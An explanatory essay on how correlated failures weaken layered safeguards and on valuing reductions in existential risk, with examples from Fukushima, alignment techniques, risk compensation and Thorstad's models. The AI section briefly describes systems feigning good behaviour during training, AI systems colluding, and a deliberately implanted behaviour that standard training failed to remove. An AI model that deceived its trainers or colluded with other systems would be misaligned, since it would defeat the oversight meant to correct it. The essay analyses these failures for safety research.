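A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and half of each one's failures come from a single cause, such as a flood, that disables all three. The flood makes them fail together 5 per cent of the time, and their separate failures coincide only about 0.01 per cent of the time. The total is about 5 per cent, fifty times the 0.1 per cent expected if the safeguards failed independently.

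Nuclear engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes it along with more detailed methods. If Q is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, then for n safeguards, any one of which would be enough,

chance that all fail ≈ ((1 − β) × Q)^n + β × Q

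The table shows the result when Q is 10 per cent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three safeguards all fail | Ten safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If safeguards fail independently, each with a 10 per cent chance, going from three to ten makes a joint failure ten million times less likely. If even 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, the same increase only halves the risk. Adding more safeguards of the same kind can never bring the risk below β × Q, where β is the share of failures with a common cause and Q is the chance that a single safeguard fails. Beyond a certain point, it is therefore better to work on the common cause.

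The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. The NRC suggests it for cases where data are scarce, but generally uses a method that also allows for a cause that disables only some of the group. For three components, let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be the shares of failure events that disable exactly one, two or all three of them. Then

chance that all fail = (α₁Q)³ + 3/2 × (α₁Q) × (α₂Q) + α₃Q

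The terms cover the cases where all three components fail separately, where two fail together and the third fails separately, and where a single event disables all three. If Q is 10 per cent and the shares are 90, 6 and 4 per cent, the probability that all three fail is about 0.55 per cent. Events that disable all three make up only 4 per cent of failure events, but they cause 72 per cent of the joint failures.

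The NRC estimates these shares from records of past failures. Nobody has such records for the defences against human extinction, so any value of β would be a guess. The handbook is still useful as a checklist of four things that can link failures: operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Using different equipment does not always prevent shared failures. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which were meant to back each other up.

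### The loss of power at Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 was a large-scale common-cause failure. *Multiple Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdowns* (Marsh, 2023) reports that a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut all six of the plant's external power supplies. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami arrived about 41 minutes later.

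The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* reports that the tsunami flooded the diesel generators and some of the batteries meant to replace them. Units 1 to 4 lost all generator and battery power, according to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The plant had outside power lines, generators and batteries, but one earthquake and the tsunami it caused disabled all three.

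Events nearby suggest that little extra independence was needed. Operators brought Unit 5 under control with power from a generator at Unit 6. The tsunami also struck the Fukushima Daini plant, where crews restored power by changing a cable and had new pump motors flown in by helicopter. One generator that still worked, or help from outside the flooded area, was more useful than several extra generators in the path of the water would have been.

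The same question applies to the defence layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, c × g × e, remains correct as long as analysts estimate each factor for a world in which the earlier layers have already failed. The earlier example used factors of 20, 50 and 10 per cent, giving a 1 per cent chance of extinction. But suppose catastrophes usually become global because international cooperation has collapsed. The survivors would then get no help from abroad, and their chance of dying out might be 30 per cent instead of 10, making the risk of extinction 3 per cent instead of 1.

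### Do AI alignment techniques share assumptions?

Advanced AI is a threat against which developers openly rely on several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth. They examine seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI system behave as people intend, to see whether the same conditions could make several of them fail:

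- Human feedback: people rate a system's answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly.
- AI feedback: another AI system does the rating, using principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system.
- Debate: two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for weaker systems, and developers use the results to train a stronger system.
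- Representation engineering: researchers find and adjust the patterns inside a system that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

Their list of seven failure conditions can be restated as assumptions that have to hold.

| Assumption | Techniques that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Developers will accept the extra cost or lower performance | Amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
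| AI abilities will not become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Systems will not learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, possibly amplification |
| AI systems will not collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly amplification and Scientist AI |
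| Training on one narrow task will not cause bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour learned in training will carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build AI systems. They also share five of the seven assumptions, so using all three may add much less protection than three independent methods would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification depend on fewer assumptions, but companies have little incentive to adopt them if they would make systems less capable. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects might be better placed to try them.

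Debate and representation engineering complement each other best among the techniques that need fewer resources. The only assumption they clearly share is that good behaviour carries over to new situations. But it is unclear whether debate works in practice, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that used it.

They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. A second safeguard fails only 5 per cent of the time, but nine-tenths of its failures happen when the first also fails, so both fail 4.5 per cent of the time. An alternative that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, would reduce joint failures to 2 per cent, so it is the better addition even though it is less reliable on its own.

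These ratings are the judgements of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory. Nobody has measured the correlations. Two techniques that rely on the same assumption can still fail at different times, and the assumption may turn out to be true. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety testing and regulation, which could fail for quite different reasons. They do cite one experiment in which several methods fell short together. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built an unwanted behaviour into a language model, and a combination of standard training methods could not reliably remove it.

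### How people react to protection

Even safeguards that fail independently may not deliver their full benefit, because people may take more risk when they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features in cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the expected fall in road deaths. But in a 2003 study of seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully.

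Something similar can happen between two layers of protection. *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* (Saleh, Tikayat Ray et al., 2019) cites an analysis of 58 accidents that found traces of over-reliance on maintenance workers to do their jobs correctly. If inspectors check less carefully because they trust the mechanics, improving the mechanics' work makes the inspections worse. In some of the accidents Saleh and his co-authors examined, the same person had done the work and inspected it, so there was hardly a second layer.

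Risk compensation requires someone who feels safer and is also able to take more risk. Storing food does not make a ten-kilometre asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. A government confident that it could feed its population through a nuclear winter might act more boldly in a crisis, but that is speculation. The concern is more serious for laboratories and AI companies, which could use a new safety measure to justify attempting more dangerous work.

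A small measure may also weaken support for a larger one. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when a "nudge" that would sign households up for green energy unless they opted out was also available. The researchers argue that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost.

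The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, and support for the nudge did not fall. This suggests that advocates of a partial response can avoid some of the damage by saying plainly how much risk would remain. However, the experiments measured only what people said they would support, and a nudge demands unusually little of people. A treaty that was hard to negotiate might not make the problem seem as easy to solve.

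An adversary, unlike a driver or a voter, reacts on purpose. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and concluded in 1993 that airport metal detectors had reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. The fall in hijackings was therefore larger than the overall gain in safety.

The size of this effect depends on how many attackers switch and how well they do on the new route. Suppose one route accounts for 80 per cent of a small risk and a measure closes it completely. If half of those attackers move to a route where they are just as likely to succeed, the measure still removes 40 per cent of the risk. If they are twice as likely to succeed on the new route, the same amount of switching cancels the whole gain. Fewer attackers will switch to a route that requires rare skills or materials.

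Punishment can also push dangerous activity out of sight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that blaming people more heavily for creating or hiding catastrophic risks would probably improve prevention, but they warn that it often leads people to conceal problems. A laboratory that fears closure may hide a small accident when reporting it could have helped others avoid a large one.

### Could safety make the eventual failure worse?

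In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) raise the much more radical objection that safety measures do harm because they work for a while. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Refusing is kinder, because she will then break a few bones instead of dying.

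Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible, and challenge readers to say which premise is false. They count an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so the first premise does not mean that extinction is certain.

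The argument is about technologies that people will make more powerful if they seem safe enough, and does not apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time. The second and third premises also fail for most natural threats, since searching for asteroids does not make them larger.

#### Three replies

Cappelen and his co-authors consider three kinds of reply. One, which they call optimism, rejects the first premise on the grounds that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so a failure need never happen. They doubt this for three reasons. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. It also requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if AI strengthens defences as fast as it increases the danger, the balance between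 them will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a failure.

The second reply is mitigation, which means assuming that a failure will happen and limiting the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that fallible people have to carry out these measures too, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. They add that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows ever faster.

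For example, suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure that is certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while one that is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does an average of 125. But if damage can't exceed 150 units, that average falls to 87.5, and the less predictable failure becomes the better one. Cappelen and his co-authors acknowledge that their argument weakens where there is a maximum level of damage. For someone who cares only about preventing extinction, there is such a maximum, since people can go extinct only once, and delaying a failure that would have killed everyone anyway adds no damage.

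Holists give the third reply, which is that we should consider more than the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly but reduces total deaths. Other holists argue that a worse first failure would teach people more, or that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. Cappelen and his co-authors accept the point about the village but doubt that AI is similar, because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones. They also say that nobody can be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligent system might ignore us.

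#### How much depends on failure being inevitable

That last concession matters for the risk of extinction. Suppose that without a safety measure, a failure is certain but has only a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, because AI is still fairly weak. With the measure, any failure would come later and involve a more powerful system. The measure raises the risk of extinction only if the chance of a later failure, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction, is more than 10 per cent.

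| Chance that a failure still happens | How likely a later failure must be to cause extinction for the measure to do harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 10% |
| 50% | More than 20% |
| 20% | More than 50% |
| Less than 10% | Impossible: the measure helps even if a later failure would kill everyone |

If failure is inevitable, any increase in its severity counts against the measure. But if the measure has a fair chance of preventing failure altogether, it would have to make a later failure much worse for the argument against it to succeed.

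Failure may never happen even if some risk always remains, provided that risk falls fast enough. If the chance of failure stays at 1 per cent every year, a failure is 99 per cent likely within 500 years. But if the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the cumulative hazard never exceeds about 0.2, which leaves about an 82 per cent chance that no failure ever happens.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the annual risk can keep falling. Limits on human reliability are a good reason to think the risk can't fall to zero while people keep building more powerful systems, but a weaker reason if people stop at some level of power or need to get through only a few dangerous decades. Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate how fast either safety or danger will grow, so their first premise remains an assumption.

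Whether the third premise holds depends on the measure. A test that reassures investors could work like the chalk, by attracting money and speeding up the development of stronger systems. A limit on how powerful systems may become would slow that development. Some measures are mixed, like handles fixed to the rock, which make the climber less likely to fall and let her slow a fall by grabbing one. Cappelen and his co-authors agree that the handles could be a great idea even though she would climb higher. Food stores and refuges are even less like the chalk, because they help people survive many disasters and do little to make AI more powerful.

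### Responses that create new risks

Some measures cause harm directly, even if nobody reacts to them. Helicopter maintenance is a well-documented example. Saleh and colleagues studied 698 accidents in the US civil fleet between 2005 and 2015 and found that flawed maintenance or inspection contributed to 14 to 21 per cent of them. Almost a third of these accidents happened within ten flight-hours of the work.

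That does not mean that maintenance does more harm than good. In 35 per cent of the cases, the error was a failure to do required work, which is an argument for more maintenance. In 57 per cent, somebody had installed or reassembled a part badly, so these errors contributed to roughly 8 to 12 per cent of all the accidents studied. The study had no unmaintained helicopters for comparison, but they would surely have crashed more often. The remedies it proposes, such as better training and an independent check of the work, would keep the benefit of maintenance while reducing the risk it adds.

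The balance is much less clear for using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, argues in *Risk–Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019) that if other deflection methods are available, nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest asteroids and those with the least warning time. Such impacts are very rare but extremely severe. But a programme to develop the explosives could make nuclear war or other violent conflict more likely.

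Baum could not determine whether the programme would raise or lower the risk of conflict, and so could not say which choice is safer overall. Most of the uncertainty is political. Astronomers can estimate how often large objects hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable record of how states behave when they keep nuclear weapons for planetary defence. Methods that avoid nuclear explosives, such as crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid, as NASA did with Dimorphos, would not raise this problem in the same form.

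### How large must a reaction be?

A short calculation often shows whether a reaction is worth worrying about. If a measure removes a share s of the risk from one threat, and people react in a way that increases what remains, the gain disappears when the remaining risk rises by

s / (1 − s)

If a measure removes 10 per cent of the risk, an 11 per cent rise in the remaining risk cancels the benefit. The remaining risk would have to double to cancel a measure that removes half, and grow tenfold to cancel one that removes 90 per cent. So the weaker a measure is, the less extra carelessness is needed to cancel it.

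The result changes if the reaction increases a different threat. A tiny rise in a large risk can then cancel the benefit of a measure against a small one, however well the measure works. Suppose a programme using nuclear explosives could remove the whole risk from ten-kilometre asteroids, which is at most about one chance in a million per century. If the chance that nuclear war causes extinction this century is 1 in 1,000, the programme does net harm once it raises that chance by more than a thousandth of its present value. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, the programme does net harm once it raises it by more than a tenth of its present value.

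A measure against a larger threat can have larger side effects and still reduce total risk. Toby Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 from all threats. On those figures, halving the pandemic risk would remove a hazard of about 0.017, and the hazard from everything else would have to rise by about 11 per cent to cancel that. A 1 per cent rise would hardly matter there, but if the risk from nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, a 1 per cent rise in it would be ten times the entire benefit of the asteroid programme.

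## Valuing a reduction when other risks remain

A response that saves humanity from one threat leaves it facing all the others, in this century and later ones. The response gains only a little time if those threats will probably end the species soon anyway, but it may save a very long future if they are small. The same gain in the chance of survival can therefore be worth very different amounts.

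### The constant-risk model

In Appendix E of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord uses a simple model to value reductions in existential risk. The philosopher David Thorstad builds on it in *High risk, low reward*. The model assumes that every century has the same extinction risk, r, and that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, which might represent the well-being of everyone alive in it. It also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, with nothing of value afterwards.

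The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying this sum by (1 − r) gives the same sum without its first term. So V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r), and since the left side equals rV,

V = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 0.8v/0.2, or 4v, if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

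Now suppose a response removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, which together come to v/r. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. The response is more likely to prevent extinction in the more dangerous world, but the future it saves there is shorter on average, and these two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only 1v.

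If the response lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the risk doesn't cancel, and the reduction is worth more when the risk is lower. One point is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent. On the rough estimate given earlier, the asteroid survey removed about one chance in 100,000 of extinction this century. The survey was worth about 0.00006v if every century carries Ord's one-in-six risk, and 0.06v, a thousand times as much, if every century carries a risk of one in 6,000.

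### Temporary and lasting reductions

A response that halves the risk in every century raises the value of the future to v(1 − r/2)/(r/2), which simplifies to v(2 − r)/r. Subtracting the original v(1 − r)/r leaves a gain of v/r. For a cut of any fraction f in every century, the gain is

(v/r) × f/(1 − f)

The table shows what different responses achieve when the risk starts at 20 per cent per century.

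| Response | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4v | – |
| Halve the risk for one century | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| Remove the risk for one century | 5v | 1v |
| Halve the risk for five centuries | 6v | 2v |
| Remove the risk for three centuries | 7v | 3v |
| Halve the risk for ten centuries | 7.3v | 3.3v |
| Halve the risk in every century | 9v | 5v |

A small permanent reduction in risk can therefore be worth more than eliminating the risk temporarily. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving it permanently is worth five times as much as eliminating it for one century, and cutting it permanently to 16.7 per cent is worth just as much as eliminating it for one century. If the risk is only 1 per cent per century, a permanent cut of about a hundredth, to 0.99 per cent, is enough to match one century without risk, because humanity can expect to benefit from the cut for much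 longer.

A partial reduction can be worth as much as a complete one if it lasts longer, and it need not last forever. In the example, halving the risk for a little over two centuries is worth as much as removing it for one century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to reductions of different durations and to worlds in which risk and value change.

It is hard to know how long a real measure would last. Thorstad finds it plausible that institutions founded today could reduce risk for several centuries, but doubts that they or their successors could do so for millions of years. Removing all risk for N centuries adds only N × v, so a reduction must last a very long time to add the value of a great many centuries.

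### Why a more dangerous world may give less reason to act

Many people who work on existential risk believe that the risk this century is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that, in most versions of the model, the first belief weakens the case for the second. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v. Removing a tenth of the risk in every century is worth only about 0.56v, and even removing nine-tenths is worth 45v. A gain of 45v is large by ordinary standards, but no known measure could reduce the risk that much in every century.

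He also considers futures in which each century is worth more than the last. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 per cent and 50v when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the cube of the number, as it might if people settled space in every direction, the same cut is worth about 60v at the higher risk and 75 million v at the lower. Faster growth makes every reduction more valuable, but it adds much more value when risk is low.

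Thorstad says that reducing existential risk may still be quite valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so. His case is harder to dismiss because he accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as present ones and that we should maximise expected value.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which the risk of extinction makes people give less weight to the future, which reduces their incentive to prevent extinction. The factor (1 − r) has the same effect in Ord's model. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the tenth century from now counts for only 11 per cent of its full value, because humanity will probably not survive that long.

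### Background risk and the price of biosecurity

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that several well-known estimates leave out background risk. His main example is a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of whether a $250 billion biosecurity programme would be good value. They assumed that the programme would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its size, and that extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ years of human life, equivalent to a population of ten billion lasting a million years.

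But people who escape a pandemic can enjoy those million years only if they escape everything else too. Let b be the biological risk per century and r the total risk, including b. One century of ten billion people contains 10¹² life-years. If the programme cuts b by 1 per cent in every century, Thorstad calculates that it adds

10¹² × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b)) life-years

If it cuts b in this century only, it adds

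10¹² × 0.01b / r life-years

The table shows the effect on one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates, in which the biological risk is between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century.

| Assumptions | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Original calculation, with no background risk | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, lasting cut | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, cut for this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |
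| Total risk of 20% per century, lasting cut | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, cut for this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a life-year, so the programme could still be worth funding by their standards in several of these cases, but it no longer looks exceptionally cost-effective.

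The correction is sound in principle, but its size depends on which risk estimates are combined. The last two rows pair a very pessimistic total risk with a very low biological risk. People who put the total near 20 per cent usually think that engineered diseases make up much of it. Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 for everything. With those figures and a reduction that lasts only this century, the second formula gives about two billion life-years at $125 each, which is close to Thorstad's benchmark for the best charities. The result still depends on the guess that $250 billion would buy a 1 per cent reduction.

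The other two mistakes Thorstad describes also concern how much future a response can save. One is to assume that a small reduction in the risk over all of history is easy to achieve. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. The other mistake is to assume that the population will stay large. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that, if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

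### If the danger is temporary

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high now and low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they acquire the technology to destroy themselves. Those that learn to control it become much safer, and the rest die out.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each. After that the risk falls permanently to a much lower level, s, and the future from then on is worth F = v(1 − s)/s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now adds

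f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × F

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v. In the second part, f × r is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and F is what humanity gains by getting through them all.

If the risk is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, F is 999v and removing this century's risk adds about 160v. If the risk stays at 20 per cent in every century, removing this century's risk adds only 1v. Thorstad's figures for removing only a tenth of this century's risk show how quickly the value falls if the danger lasts longer.

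| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

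A short dangerous period partly reverses the effect of pessimism. The second part of the formula contains r × (1 − r)^(N−1), which is largest when r is 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, reducing the risk by a given proportion is worth more when the risk is higher, up to 50 per cent per century. If the danger lasts ten centuries, this is true only up to 10 per cent.

Temporary measures also become far more valuable, because surviving a temporary danger has a lasting benefit. If two dangerous centuries each carry a 20 per cent risk, removing the risk in this century leaves an 80 per cent chance of surviving both. Halving it in both centuries leaves an 81 per cent chance, so the partial measure is again slightly better, but it has to last only until the danger passes.

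### Would the risk really fall?

Pessimists think the risk is high because people have developed powerful technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful still, so anyone who expects the risk to fall needs to explain why. He considers three explanations and finds them all inconclusive.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord suggests, for example, that it could become more patient and united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting the world would give a government at most 20 times as many people to protect, whereas the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. This comparison is loose, because a government with 20 times as much at stake might reduce the risk by much more or much less than a factor of 20. But he is right that neither Sagan nor Ord explains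 how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic explanation in 2020. In his model,

risk = constant × C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of ordinary goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra goods and have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, H then grows fast enough to drive the risk towards zero. A commenter in the forum discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* reasons along similar lines that richer societies would keep reducing the risk until the next improvement cost more than it was worth.

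Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a safer future, but he has two main objections. First, danger in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists fear technology itself. Research into safety can also create new dangers. In his example, someone could use asteroid deflection to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Second, the model assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, but each country has a reason to leave the work to others, and voters may care little about people who will live centuries from now.

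The last explanation is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. Thorstad accepts that this would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his total. An engineered disease or a hostile AI system might well reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but people will not build them for many millennia, and a time of perils that long would probably kill everyone first.

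Thorstad deliberately leaves out another possible explanation, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage the risks. He says the argument raises too many open questions to settle in one paper. The omission is still significant, because many of the pessimists he is answering consider AI one of the largest dangers and may expect it to determine how safe later centuries are.

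### Replies based on uncertainty

The case for reducing risk does not require proof that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk will be 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, and a 90 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7v, seventeen times as much as if the risk were certain to stay high. To bring the value back to about 0.1v, Thorstad would have to show that a safe future is very unlikely, and his objections to the three explanations do not show this.

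*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, makes a similar point about the long-run risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used a risk of 0.1 per cent per year, while Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that this was at least ten times too high. Over a century, Stern's rate comes to about 9.5 per cent, and a rate ten times lower comes to about 1 per cent. Surviving this century is therefore worth 10.5v at Stern's rate and 100.5v at the lower one. If the two rates are equally likely to be right, the expected value is 55.5v, the same as with a constant risk of 1.8 per cent per century. That is much closer to the lower risk than to Stern's, because most of the expected value comes from the possibility that the world is fairly safe.

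This raises the value of a response that lowers the risk by a known number of percentage points. But a response that removes a known share of a constant risk is still worth f × v, whichever economist is right.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that the stakes could be immense even if the risk never falls close to zero. Advanced technology might allow people to create enormous well-being in a short time before they die out, so v in the model could become very large within a few centuries. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that someone who believed this might prefer to speed up the development of space, so the argument does not clearly favour safety. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that any chance of creating infinite value, however small, would outweigh everything else. Many philosophers regard such a result as a reason to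 distrust the reasoning, and the more modest replies about uncertainty do not depend on it.

### What kind of future does a response save?

All these calculations assume that a world saved by a response has the same prospects as any other surviving world. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges this assumption. Preventing extinction in the next few decades makes the worst futures less likely, but the futures that replace them may be only slightly better. In an extreme case, the last human would die in 2050 instead of 2049. The post argues that anyone who claims a permanent benefit should give evidence for it.

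The comparison with a missing pen, which is far more likely to be in the house than on Mars, is not very convincing. People who survive one disaster do not normally die a year later unless something else kills them. However, the objection has some force against measures that work only after a global catastrophe. If emergency food or a refuge saves a few thousand people, they will have lost most of the industry and knowledge that could protect them from the next disaster.

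If the survivors face a higher risk, q, in every later century, saving them is worth at most v/q, and the gain is at most f × r × v/q. Suppose this century's risk is 20 per cent, and a refuge removes all of it by preserving a small group who then face a 50 per cent risk per century. The refuge is worth at most 0.4v, and less if a devastated century is worth less than an ordinary one, while preventing the disaster would have been worth v. But survivors who rebuilt within a few centuries could recover most of what the disaster had put at risk.

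### Paying to avert several catastrophes

None of these calculations compares the value of a response with its cost to the rest of society. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it is a mistake to judge large programmes one at a time. Each programme leaves people with less to spend, so paying for the next one hurts more. Averting one catastrophe also changes how much people would gain by averting another.

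In one of their examples, society consumes 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit at a later date, but two catastrophes are certain to happen before then. Each would cut later consumption by half, so together they would leave a quarter. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption in both periods. Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as

−(1/consumption today + 1/later consumption)

This means that people suffer more from losing a given amount when they are poorer. A number closer to zero is better.

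| Policy | Consumption today | Later consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

While both catastrophes threaten, society would be willing to give up 40 per cent of its consumption to avert one of them. Averting either one costs only 35 per cent, so each programme passes a cost-benefit test. But once society has averted one, it expects to be richer, so losing half of its later consumption would hurt less. It would then give up only 33 per cent of what it has left to avert the other, which is less than the cost. It should therefore avert one and accept the other, although averting both would still be better than doing nothing.

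Choosing the best programme first and then adding others can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck convert each programme's benefit and cost into welfare terms, B and K, and show that the best set of programmes is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / product of the (1 + K)s

Suppose the first programme has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The first alone scores 1.33, higher than either of the others alone. All three together score 1.37, but the two smaller programmes together score 1.41, so the programme with the highest individual score should be left out.

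Partial measures are fairly valuable in this framework. With the same view of welfare, a society that would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to eliminate a catastrophe would give up 25 per cent to halve its likelihood. That is more than half as much, because the first part of the reduction is the most valuable to a society that still faces the rest of the risk.

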